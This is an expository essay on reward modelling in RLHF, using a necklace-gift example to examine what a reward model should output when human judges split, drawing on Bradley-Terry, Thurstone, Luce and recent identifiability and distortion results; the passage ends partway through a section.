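# Should reward models express uncertainty when human judges split?

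## Reward models, split votes and three kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a program that scores answers written by a language model. Developers fit it to human judgments, most often comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Judges often disagree about which answer is better. Researchers disagree about what the reward model should output when that happens, because an even split can have several causes.

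*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four judgments each. The prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and gave a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. If ten people had judged this pair, and six had chosen the long answer and four the short one, it would be a contested pair, meaning two answers over which the population of judges divides nearly evenly.

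### From votes to scores

Reward models are used in a wider procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they let the language model, now called the policy, generate answers, and they adjust it so that answers with high scores become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a reward model that outputs one number per answer. It also subtracted a penalty when the policy moved away from its starting model. This KL penalty, usually weighted by a tunable constant λ, guards against over-optimization, which is training past the point where a higher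 score still means a better answer.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the policy for correct ones. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly deals with style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The necklace question falls into this category because there is no answer key to check responses against.

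Nearly all of this work turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Call the difference between the scores of the two answers the margin, m. The model assumes that the probability of a judge preferring the first answer is

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of zero gives 50%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. (One can derive the formula by supposing that each judge's valuation varies at random around a fixed value.)

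To fit the scores, developers minimize the log loss, which for a single vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that vote. Averaged over the ten votes on the necklace pair, with the long answer as the first, it is

L(m) = −0.6 ln σ(m) − 0.4 ln σ(−m).

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − 0.6, which is zero when the predicted probability is 60%, at m = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. So a reward model trained on all ten votes has the lowest loss when it scores the long answer about 0.405 higher, and any larger margin increases the loss.

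Now suppose that the dataset records only the winner, "long answer preferred" (a hard label), rather than the 60% (a soft label). The loss becomes −ln σ(m), and its slope, σ(m) − 1, is negative everywhere. Increasing the margin therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite margin minimizes it.

| Margin | Predicted probability for the long answer | Loss with all ten votes | Loss with the winner only |
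|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.007 | 0.007 |

No actual reward model ends up with an infinite margin. The same parameters have to score every other pair too, and Lambert notes that developers commonly make just one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the loss may have no minimum, and they add a penalty on large scores to guarantee one. But with a winner-only label, choices like these limit the margin, and the four dissenting votes have no influence on it.

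The best margin depends on how the winner was chosen. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward-modeling datasets typically compare any given pair of answers only once. If one judge drawn at random supplies that label, about 60% of labels over many similar pairs will favour the long answer, and the best margin is again about 0.405. Majority labels exaggerate the lead. On pairs like this one, a panel of ten would pick the long answer about 63% of the time and the short one about 17%, and would tie otherwise. If developers drop the ties, nearly 80% of the remaining labels favour the long answer, and the best margin rises to about 1.3. With a hundred judges per pair, about 97% of panels would pick the long answer.

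This qualifies a complaint in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) that the Bradley-Terry loss collapses preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 onto the same hard label. The collapse happens in the labels, before anyone computes the loss. The loss can also be computed from vote shares, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges, though the paper argues that shares alone are not enough.

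### Checking the probabilities

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives the first answer a 60% chance of being chosen, judges should choose that answer 60% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, computes it by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency across the bins. For example, if the first answer wins 70 of 100 pairs predicted at 90%, and 60 of 100 pairs predicted at 60%, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.1.

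Good calibration doesn't guarantee good predictions. If the evaluation includes each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, a model that outputs 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If the true vote shares on two pairs are 80% and 40%, a model that predicts 60% for both passes the calibration test despite being wrong about each.

The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. On the necklace pair, a prediction of 60% misses by 0.4 on six votes and by 0.6 on four, for a score of 0.24. Predicting 50% scores 0.25, and predicting 90% scores 0.33. Predicting the true share gives the best score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. (Log loss is one too, which is why its minimum is at 60%.) The remaining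 0.24 comes from the judges' disagreement, and no prediction can remove it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid this minimum by taking the squared error against the vote share directly, one pair at a time, so a prediction of 60% scores zero.

All of this requires knowing the vote share, and usually nobody does. Ten votes are only a sample, so if 75% of the whole population preferred the long answer, a panel of ten would still split 6 to 4 about 15% of the time. With four judges, as in MultiPref, a population that favours the long answer 60 to 40 produces a tie in 35% of panels and a win for the short answer in 18%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) makes the general point that an inconclusive vote is not evidence of equality, because the panel may have been too small. The information in each vote shrinks with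 the square of the distance between the population's share and one half, so telling 55% from an even split takes about four times as many votes as telling 60% from one. Even small panels are hard to find, because preference datasets that keep each annotator's label are scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026).

### Three meanings of "uncertain"

People who ask for a reward model that expresses uncertainty may want any of three different quantities.

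One kind of uncertainty is a predicted probability near one half for a pair of answers. An ordinary scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single score, already supplies this. Applying σ to the difference between the two scores gives the probability, so a margin of 0.405 becomes 60%. Hahami and colleagues' statement that scalar models trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood "provide no uncertainty" is therefore too strong, though it is fair for the other two kinds.

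Another is a spread of values for a single answer. The 53-word reply may be worth a lot to someone in a hurry and very little to someone who wanted advice, and one score cannot record both facts. A distributional reward model outputs a distribution in place of a score. In the Gaussian version that Fang and colleagues use, each answer has a mean and a standard deviation, and the probability of preferring the first is

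Φ((mean₁ − mean₂) / √(sd₁² + sd₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the means lie 0.25 apart and the combined standard deviation in the denominator be 1, and the vote comes out at about 60 to 40. Let the means lie 2.5 apart and the combined standard deviation be 10, and the vote is the same. In the first case judges' valuations sit close together. In the second they are scattered widely, and many individual judges care a great deal. A scalar model fitted to either population arrives at the same margin of 0.405, since, as Fang and colleagues put it, shrinking the margin is the only way it can express disagreement.

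The last is an error bar showing how far off the model's own score could be. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports training ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings. They gave the same answer different scores, so at least part of any one model's score is due to chance in training. *RewardUQ* expresses this kind of uncertainty as an upper and a lower bound on each score. If the two necklace answers differ by 0.405 and each score could be off by 0.3 in either direction, the margin lies between −0.195 and 1.005, and the predicted probability between 45% and 73%.

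Error bars and disagreement are easy to mix up because they can produce identical predictions. If two reward models both give the long answer 60%, their average is 60% and the variance of a vote with that probability is 0.24, all of it from disagreement among judges. If one model instead gives 90% and the other 30%, the average and total variance are the same, but 0.09 of the variance comes from the difference between the models. More data would remove that part but not the disagreement. After a million votes on the necklace pair, the error bar would be negligible, and the population would still split 60 to 40. Variation among judges is disagreement uncertainty, which machine-learning papers call aleatoric, and uncertainty that more data would reduce is model uncertainty, which they call epistemic.

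The literature does not distinguish these kinds of uncertainty carefully. Fang and colleagues use "distribution of rewards" to mean variation in how people value an answer. Hahami and colleagues use nearly the same words for a distribution that represents ignorance, obtained from several trained models or from a Bayesian calculation. *RewardUQ* adopts the common assumption that each answer has one fixed reward and that all the randomness lies in the vote, which leaves no spread of values for a reward model to report.

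Since a scalar model can output 60%, the dispute is only about whether such models do output something near 60% on pairs where people split 6 to 4, and whether that one probability is enough. Sun and colleagues would say it is more than enough, because in their view a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and any transformation of the scores that keeps the order will do. This seems right when a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, but wrong when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, because the size of a score advantage then determines how far the policy moves to obtain it.

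### What a split might be

One position treats splits mainly as errors to remove. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, model a preference dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable comparisons and benchmark thirteen methods for removing the unreliable ones or flipping their labels. One method averages the margins of eight reward models and treats the 10% to 40% of pairs with the smallest margins as mislabeled. The necklace pair could be among them even if its margin of 0.405 were measured correctly. Dataset builders do something similar by hand. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark and dataset for reward models, discarded 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. A second position takes the Bradley-Terry formula literally and treats the split as a measurement showing that the long answer is slightly better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May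 Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, partly accept this reading. In their account, someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak but quantifiable preference, and training on it can be defensible.

Halpern and colleagues argue that split votes reflect plural preferences that no single score can represent. They would replace the single reward model with a small weighted set, in which models with 60% of the weight favour the long necklace answer and models with 40% favour the short one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to a line of language research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and differing values, rather than to measurement error alone. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, raises the more worrying possibility that the judges missed something. If the long answer states in its fifth paragraph that silver never tarnishes,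 every judge who notices will choose the short answer, but most judges skim, so the vote stays near even. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and argues that subtle misalignment is found in the second kind. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some judges may have no preference at all and choose an answer only because the task requires it.

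These positions lead to incompatible ways of handling the same ten votes: deleting the pair, training towards a margin of 0.405, keeping several scores, or finding a judge with more time. Each could be right about some pairs, but we cannot tell from a 6 to 4 count which is right for a given pair.

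## Scaling theory: how an even split can measure a small difference in value

The idea that a close vote measures a small difference comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Gustav Fechner founded the field in 1860 with *Elemente der Psychophysik*. Sensations have no obvious unit, so Fechner used the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer can detect. Weber's law, an earlier finding, states that this change is a fixed fraction of the stimulus. If the fraction for lifted weights were 2%, going from 100 to 200 grams would take about 35 just noticeable steps, and going from 200 to 400 grams would take another 35. Fechner assumed that every step feels equally large. *Fechnerian Scaling* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2021) explains that these two assumptions imply that the felt difference between two weights depends only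 on their ratio, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

But a just noticeable difference has no exact threshold. Someone who compares 100 grams with 101 will call the second weight heavier on some trials and lighter on others. Dzhafarov and Colonius therefore start from the psychometric function, which gives the probability that an observer judges stimulus y to be greater than stimulus x. In the simplest version, this probability is one half when y equals x. The slope of the curve at that point measures how quickly the observer's judgments become consistent as y moves away from x. Adding up these slopes for every point between two stimuli gives the subjective distance between them, so the distance is calculated entirely from comparisons that are nearly even.

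### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Fechner's method needs a physical scale, but many qualities that people compare, such as the excellence of handwriting, don't have one. Thurstone removed this requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He observed that just noticeable differences exist only because observers give different answers about the same pair on different occasions, so he used this inconsistency as the unit of measurement.

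In Thurstone's account, an observer's impression of a handwriting sample's excellence varies from one look to the next. The most common impression is the sample's scale value. The standard deviation of the impressions is its "discriminal dispersion", which is large for an ambiguous sample. When an observer compares two samples, they pick the one that makes the better impression at that moment. Economists now call models of this type random utility models.

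The formula takes two steps. Let the impressions of A and B be normally distributed with means μA and μB, standard deviations σA and σB, and correlation ρ. Their difference is then also normal, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone didn't claim to know that impressions of excellence are normally distributed. He defined the scale as the spacing that makes them so, and noted that one can test the definition, because a single spacing has to work for every sample in the set.

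The full formula has too many unknowns to be usable. If each pair has its own correlation, every new comparison brings a new unknown with it, and the unknowns always outnumber the observed vote shares. Thurstone simplified in stages. With one correlation for the whole set, five samples are enough, because they give ten vote shares and leave nine quantities to estimate. The simplest version, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and all the dispersions to the same value, which serves as the unit. The denominator is then √2, and reading the formula backwards gives

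μA − μB = 1.4142 × x,

where x is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the vote share. For the necklace pair, a 60% share gives x = 0.253, so the long answer is better by 0.36 dispersions.

Thurstone wrote the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. Preference datasets are closer to what he called Case II, in which many people judge each pair once. He thought extending the law to a group was reasonable for practical purposes, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". This condition is doubtful for AI answers, because opposed groups of judges are one of the main alternative explanations for a contested pair.

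Thurstone also made clear that equal vote shares can come from unequal gaps. His paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three handwriting samples, A, B and C, whose dispersions grow by half at each step. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the second gap is one and a half times as large as the first. Under Case V, the two gaps would come out equal. His 1932 paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a way to estimate the dispersions and a criterion for deciding whether a set of data allows Case V.

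### Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone used a normal one. Economists arrived at the logistic curve by a different route, starting from a rule the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. His choice axiom describes choices themselves, with no hidden impressions behind them. It says that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. If the axiom holds, one can give each option a positive number v such that the probability of choosing it from any set is its v divided by the sum of the v's in that set. If the long necklace answer has a v of 3 and the short one has a v of 2, judges choose the long one 60% of the time. The logarithms of these numbers behave exactly like reward-model scores, and the difference between them, ln 3 − ln 2, is 0.405, the same margin as before.

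Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes how the two theories turned out to be nearly the same. Luce had already published a table showing that his axiom and Thurstone's Case V make almost identical predictions for pairs. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley then found that the two theories are exactly equivalent if the impressions in Thurstone's model follow a double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution.

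The proof is short. A Gumbel variable X is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable Y, the kind that describes the waiting time until a random event. Write each option's scale value as u = ln v. Then

1. A wins when uA + XA is greater than uB + XB.
2. Taking exponentials of both sides, A wins when vA/YA is greater than vB/YB, which is the same as YA/vA being smaller than YB/vB.
3. Each of these last two quantities is a waiting time, and they end at rates vA and vB. The comparison has become a race between two random alarms.
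4. The chance that A's alarm rings first is the integral of vA·e^(−vA·t)·e^(−vB·t) over all times t, which is vA / (vA + vB).
5. Dividing top and bottom by vA gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(uA − uB))), the Bradley-Terry formula.

The race works for any number of alarms, so the same argument yields Luce's rule for larger sets.

Yellott's own contribution was to ask whether Gumbel noise is the only kind that satisfies Luce's axiom. It isn't for pairs, because some strange distributions also have differences that follow the logistic curve. So if pairwise votes follow that curve, no number of them can establish that the noise was Gumbel. Normal noise is an exception, because no other model with independent, identically distributed noise matches all of its predictions for pairs. Once judges also choose among three options, only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom. Yellott conjectured that three options would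 be enough to tell any two noise distributions apart but later found a counterexample, which doesn't affect the result about Gumbel noise.

The choice of curve matters little for close votes. If 60% of judges prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the logistic and normal curves both predict that 69% will prefer A to C. A third model that Yellott discusses, in which an option wins by crossing a threshold, predicts 68%. If both shares are 90%, the predictions are 98.8%, 99.5% and 98% respectively. The odds implied by these percentages differ by a factor of up to four, so the gap in value inferred from a lopsided vote depends heavily on the assumed curve.

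Yellott also gave a reason why Luce's rule might hold. Suppose someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Among Thurstone models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel version guarantees this.

Economists reinterpreted the noise as differences in taste between people. McFadden (2000), in *Economic Choices*, recalls that before the 1960s they usually treated a market as if it were one representative person. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden instead describes a population with varied tastes, in which a price change tips some people from one option to another and leaves the rest where they were. The choice probability is then the fraction of people on one side of the tipping point, and each person may be perfectly consistent. This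 fits preference datasets better than a single wavering observer does, since the votes on a pair normally come from different people. It also changes the "value" of an answer from the centre of one person's impressions to the centre of a population's tastes.

### Why agreement measures less than disagreement

All these models use variation in judgments to estimate how far apart the answers are in value. Without that variation, votes give only the order of the answers. If three answers were worth 0, 1 and 10, judges who made no errors and shared the same values would unanimously prefer the second to the first and the third to the second. They would vote the same way if the answers were worth 0, 1 and 2.

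The effect also shows in how precisely a given number of votes measures a gap. A share p estimated from n votes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), changes by 1/(p(1−p)) for each unit change in p. Multiplying the two gives the approximate standard error of the estimated gap:

1 / √(n·p(1−p)).

With 100 votes, it comes to the following.

| Votes for the first answer, out of 100 | Estimated gap (log-odds) | Standard error |
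|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 1.0 |
| 100 | no finite estimate | not defined |

Among 100 votes, a change from 50 to 51 moves the estimated gap by 0.04, but a change from 98 to 99 moves it by 0.70, so a lopsided split measures the gap less precisely. A developer would need about 2,500 votes to measure the gap at a 99% share as precisely as 100 votes measure it at an even split. Thurstone had noted the same difference in precision between shares of 0.99 and 0.55, and proposed weighting them accordingly. His normal-curve formula gives the 0.55 share about nine times the weight of the 0.99 share. The logistic formula gives it 25 times the weight, because the logistic distribution has heavier tails.

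A unanimous vote gives only a lower bound on the gap. If all 100 judges choose the first answer, the population's share is above 97% with 95% confidence, which puts the gap above 3.5, but it could be 4 or 40. As with winner-only labels, the votes alone don't keep the estimate finite, so its size depends on whatever does, such as a penalty on large scores. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes the same problem in sports when a player wins every match.

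*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017), which deals mostly with image quality, advises experimenters to compare images of similar quality, so that observers sometimes confuse them, and to skip comparisons with obvious results. Its unit of quality is the gap at which 75% of observers choose the same image, a unit similar to Fechner's. For larger ranges of quality, it suggests showing observers two pairs of images and asking which pair differs more.

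An even split measures the size of the gap in value much better than its direction. A 50 to 50 vote among 100 judges puts the log-odds gap between about −0.4 and 0.4, a narrow range, but one that includes zero, so either answer could be ahead. The split also measures the gap only relative to the judges' own variability. If a second panel values the necklace answers the same way on average, but with half the spread, Case V predicts that the answer with 60% of the first panel's votes will get 69% of the second's. A "small difference in value" is therefore small relative to how much these judges vary, and a careless panel can make any difference look small.

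### Constant errors or varying values

A developer who regards split votes as mistakes implicitly assumes a different model. In its simplest form, every pair has a correct winner and each label flips with some fixed probability. If that probability is 40%, the better answer gets 60% of the vote in every pair, whether it is slightly better or vastly better. The vote share then contains no information about the size of the gap, and more votes only help identify the winner. Under random utility, the share rises smoothly from 50% as the gap grows.

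In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone warns against confusing discriminal dispersion with the ordinary error of observation. Dispersion belongs to a single stimulus and lies on the psychological scale, while an observational error is a physical quantity that normally combines the effects of two stimuli. In *The Measurement of Value*, he describes dispersion as a useful indication of how ambiguous each stimulus is to the people judging it.

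Data can distinguish the two models. One could take a good answer, make it worse in small steps, and have judges compare each version with the original. If the flip rate is constant, the original's vote share should jump to its final level as soon as there is a clear winner and stay there, whereas under random utility it should climb gradually. Over many unrelated pairs, a constant flip rate would also make vote shares cluster around two values, such as 40% and 60%, with few between or beyond them.

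Chains of comparisons provide another test. Under Luce's rule, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call this the product rule and note that it classically characterizes Luce's model when all choices are between two options. If 60% of judges prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then 69% should prefer A to C under Luce's rule. With a constant flip rate, the figure would be 60% again.

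Cattelan reprints data that can be used to try this. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna which of two foreign universities they would rather visit, for all 15 pairs of six universities. Among students with a preference between London and Paris, 67% chose London. Combining those odds with Paris's results against each of the other four universities predicts London's results against them.

| University | Paris preferred to it | London preferred to it, predicted | London preferred to it, observed |
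|---|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen | 58% | 74% | 74% |
| Barcelona | 59% | 75% | 76% |
| Milan | 67% | 81% | 80% |
| Stockholm | 74% | 86% | 88% |

A single flip rate could not produce the last column. London clearly beats all four universities, but its share of the vote ranges from 74% to 88%, and with nearly 300 votes per pair the sampling error is only two or three percentage points. The product rule predicts these results well, though it does less well elsewhere in the data. When used to compare Paris with St. Gallen by way of Milan, it predicts a 66% vote for Paris. The students gave Paris 58%, though chance could still explain the difference.

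This evidence comes from students choosing between universities, and it probably does not carry over to AI answers unchanged. Judging two long texts is harder than naming a favourite city, and paid annotators have less reason to care. In real votes, most judges probably respond to the gap in value, while a few click at random or misread the instructions. Suppose that 5% of labels flip regardless of the pair. A true share of 60% then appears as 59%, and the inferred gap hardly changes, from 0.41 to 0.36. A true share of 99% appears as 94%, and the inferred gap falls from 4.6 to 2.8. Constant errors of this kind distort lopsided votes most and contested ones very little, so they are a poor reason for deleting contested pairs.

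The contrast disappears if the flip rate can vary with the gap in value. A flip rate that is near one half for answers of similar value and falls towards zero as the gap grows gives a random utility model. Someone who says that judges make more mistakes on close pairs may therefore agree entirely with someone who says that votes measure the gap. They disagree about the data only if the errors have some cause other than closeness, such as a flaw that judges with limited attention overlook.

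### When values move together

Case V assumes that the two values vary independently, or at least that their correlation is the same for every pair. Yellott shows that a shared correlation amounts to adding the same random quantity to both options. This cannot affect which one wins, so the correlation only changes the unit of measurement. Correlations that differ from pair to pair are a much bigger problem.

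Suppose the values of two answers each have a variance of 1, and their means are 0.2 apart. If the values vary independently, the denominator in Thurstone's formula is √2, and the better answer gets Φ(0.14), or 56%, of the votes. If they correlate at 0.99, the denominator shrinks to √0.02, and the better answer gets Φ(1.41), or 92%. With that correlation, a gap of just 0.02 is enough for a 56% vote. A developer who applies Case V to two pairs with 56% votes could therefore be wrong about the gap in one of them by a factor of ten.

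High correlations should be common among AI answers. Someone who likes numbered lists will like both the long necklace answer and a copy of it with one error corrected, and someone who finds the original tedious will find the copy tedious too. These tastes shift both values together, so they cancel in the comparison and only the correction makes a difference. They don't cancel when a judge compares the long answer with the 53-word reply.

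Thurstone thought that two opposing effects on the correlation would mostly cancel out. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both samples, which raises the correlation. Seeing a fine sample can also make the one next to it look worse, which lowers it. He considered zero a safe assumption for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings. That may have been fair for samples by different children, but it is less convincing when both answers come from the same language model and share most of their content.

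The economist Gérard Debreu made similarity the basis of a famous objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. The example concerns recordings of a Debussy quartet and of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony. Suppose that a listener chooses the Debussy over the Beethoven 60% of the time. Now add a second recording of the same symphony under another conductor, and let the listener be indifferent between the two conductors. Luce's rule assigns the numbers 3, 2 and 2, so the Debussy's share falls to 3/7, or 43%. A listener who preferred Debussy now usually plays Beethoven, merely because there are two copies of it. One would expect the second recording to take its share mainly from the first. (Yellott's drinks example avoids this by duplicating every option equally.)

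The objection about three options also applies to reward models, which are trained on pairs, because similarity causes problems in pairs too. Suppose answer B′ is answer B with one small error fixed, and 95% of judges prefer B′ to B. Suppose also that a quite different answer, A, beats each of them about 60% to 40%. The product rule then predicts an even split between B′ and B. The gap between them is 2.9 in log-odds according to the direct comparison, but about zero according to the comparisons with A. No set of single scores fits all three votes, so a reward model trained on them will learn a compromise that is wrong about each.

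One reply to Debreu is to keep random utility and let the correlations vary, as in Thurstone's full formula. Cattelan reviews such models and the numerical difficulties that have limited their use. These models require far more data than Case V, and pairwise votes cannot determine all their parameters. *Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2018) shows that options can split evenly in every pair and still differ in how much their values vary. By its formula, if three independent options have the same mean but standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, the most variable one comes first in 43% of three-way choices and the other two in 29% each, even though every two-way vote splits 50 to 50. This is a difficulty for reward models that try to learn a variance for each answer from pairwise comparisons alone.

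Another reply keeps a single value for each option and lets the difficulty of the comparison depend on the pair. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies the moderate utility model, in which the vote depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the two options. Options that are easy to compare lie close together. Thurstone's denominator is one such distance, so his full formula is a special case. The model gives up strong transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of the two shares. It keeps moderate transitivity, which requires only the smaller share. He and Natenzon describe a range of known cases in which the strong requirement fails and the moderate one holds, and report that the moderate requirement predicts new choices considerably better than weaker ones.

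*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from snack foods, in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and only 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If votes reflected only gaps in value, the last figure would be at least 84%, and the product rule predicts 88%. Si shows that a population of perfectly consistent people would produce the same figures if 39% of them always preferred fruit snacks to KitKat, so the results don't require chocolate and fruit to be hard to compare. Across this dataset and another on how similar images look, differences in taste alone explained the failures of transitivity better than difficulty of comparison did.

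Votes can sometimes distinguish a mixture of tastes from difficulty in comparing the answers. Suppose that 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and only 60% prefer A to C. Si proves that no mixture of tastes can produce this pattern if each person's choices depend only on gaps in value, but a single person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce it. This test needs at least three answers to the same prompt, with votes on every pair. With only two answers, Case V can fit any vote short of unanimity perfectly, because the one gap in value can be set to match the one vote share.

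## Mathematical results: what else can produce an even split

Scaling theory converts a vote share into a gap in value by assuming that judges' valuations vary in the same way for every answer, that judges examine every pair equally closely, and that each judge can reduce what they see to one number. Recent mathematical work drops these assumptions and studies identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an unknown quantity. Unlimited votes generally would not determine the gap in value between two answers.

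### Opposed preferences

Suppose that 60% of people gain 1 from getting answer A instead of answer B, and 40% lose 4. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry reward model gives it a margin of 0.405. But the average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so people do better on average with B. A still wins because votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses.

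Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly but seriously harms students who need it. The researchers call family income "hidden context" here, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. A judge's identity, the criterion they apply and their passing moods also count.

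With three or more answers, a single score per answer usually can't match the vote on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average share of the vote against the others. The theorem assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often.

1. Where the loss is lowest, its slope is zero for every score. For answer A, the slope is the sum, over all other answers C, of the predicted share for A against C minus the observed share.
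2. So for each answer, the predicted shares add up to the same total as the observed shares.
3. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every opponent, which gives A the higher predicted total.
4. A must then have the higher observed total as well, so the ranking by score is the ranking by average vote share.

If people's valuations of each answer vary independently around its average, and the variation has the same distribution for every answer, Borda count agrees with average value and the fitted scores put the answers in the right order. Thurstone's Case V satisfies this condition, so the theorem is not a problem for a developer who believes Case V. The order can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others do, as in this example from the paper.

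| Answer | Value to different people | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 |

A beats B with 60% of the vote, A beats C with 60%, and B beats C with 90%. Every majority favours the answer with the higher average value. But A's average share is 60% and B's is 65%, because B beats C by so much. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B, although 60% actually do.

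If each person ranks all the answers, an answer's Borda count is also its average percentile across people. A person's favorite answer gets the same percentile whether they adore it or like it only slightly more than the rest, so extreme values lose most of their weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the answers were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. An answer at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but by Borda count it ranks level with an answer that everyone values at 0.4. The scores from ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count closely. The paper doesn't treat this as purely a defect, since a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

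Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C can help A by voting for C over B, which lowers B's average.

A different voting rule could fix some of this. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents an answer beats by a majority, would put A first in the example, and it needs only the same vote shares. But no rule can rank the answers correctly in both of the following populations. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the other, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to half, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50 to 50 however many people vote, so any method that turns votes into scores must give both the same scores and rank the answers wrongly in at least one.

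### How much can be lost

These examples assume that people always vote for the option they prefer, however slight the preference. Real judges are less consistent, but they waver less when their preferences are strong, so their votes carry some information about strength. Suppose the 60% who gain 1 from A and the 40% who lose 4 vote with Bradley-Terry noise. The first group then votes for A 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time. A's total share is 45%, so B wins, as it should. But if all the stakes are five times as large, the two groups vote for A 99% and almost 0% of the time, and A wins again with 60%, because people who already vote consistently can't show a stronger preference through their votes.

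Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value users can lose this way. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and prefers one answer to another with probability σ(β × difference in value), where β measures how consistent users are. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable value.

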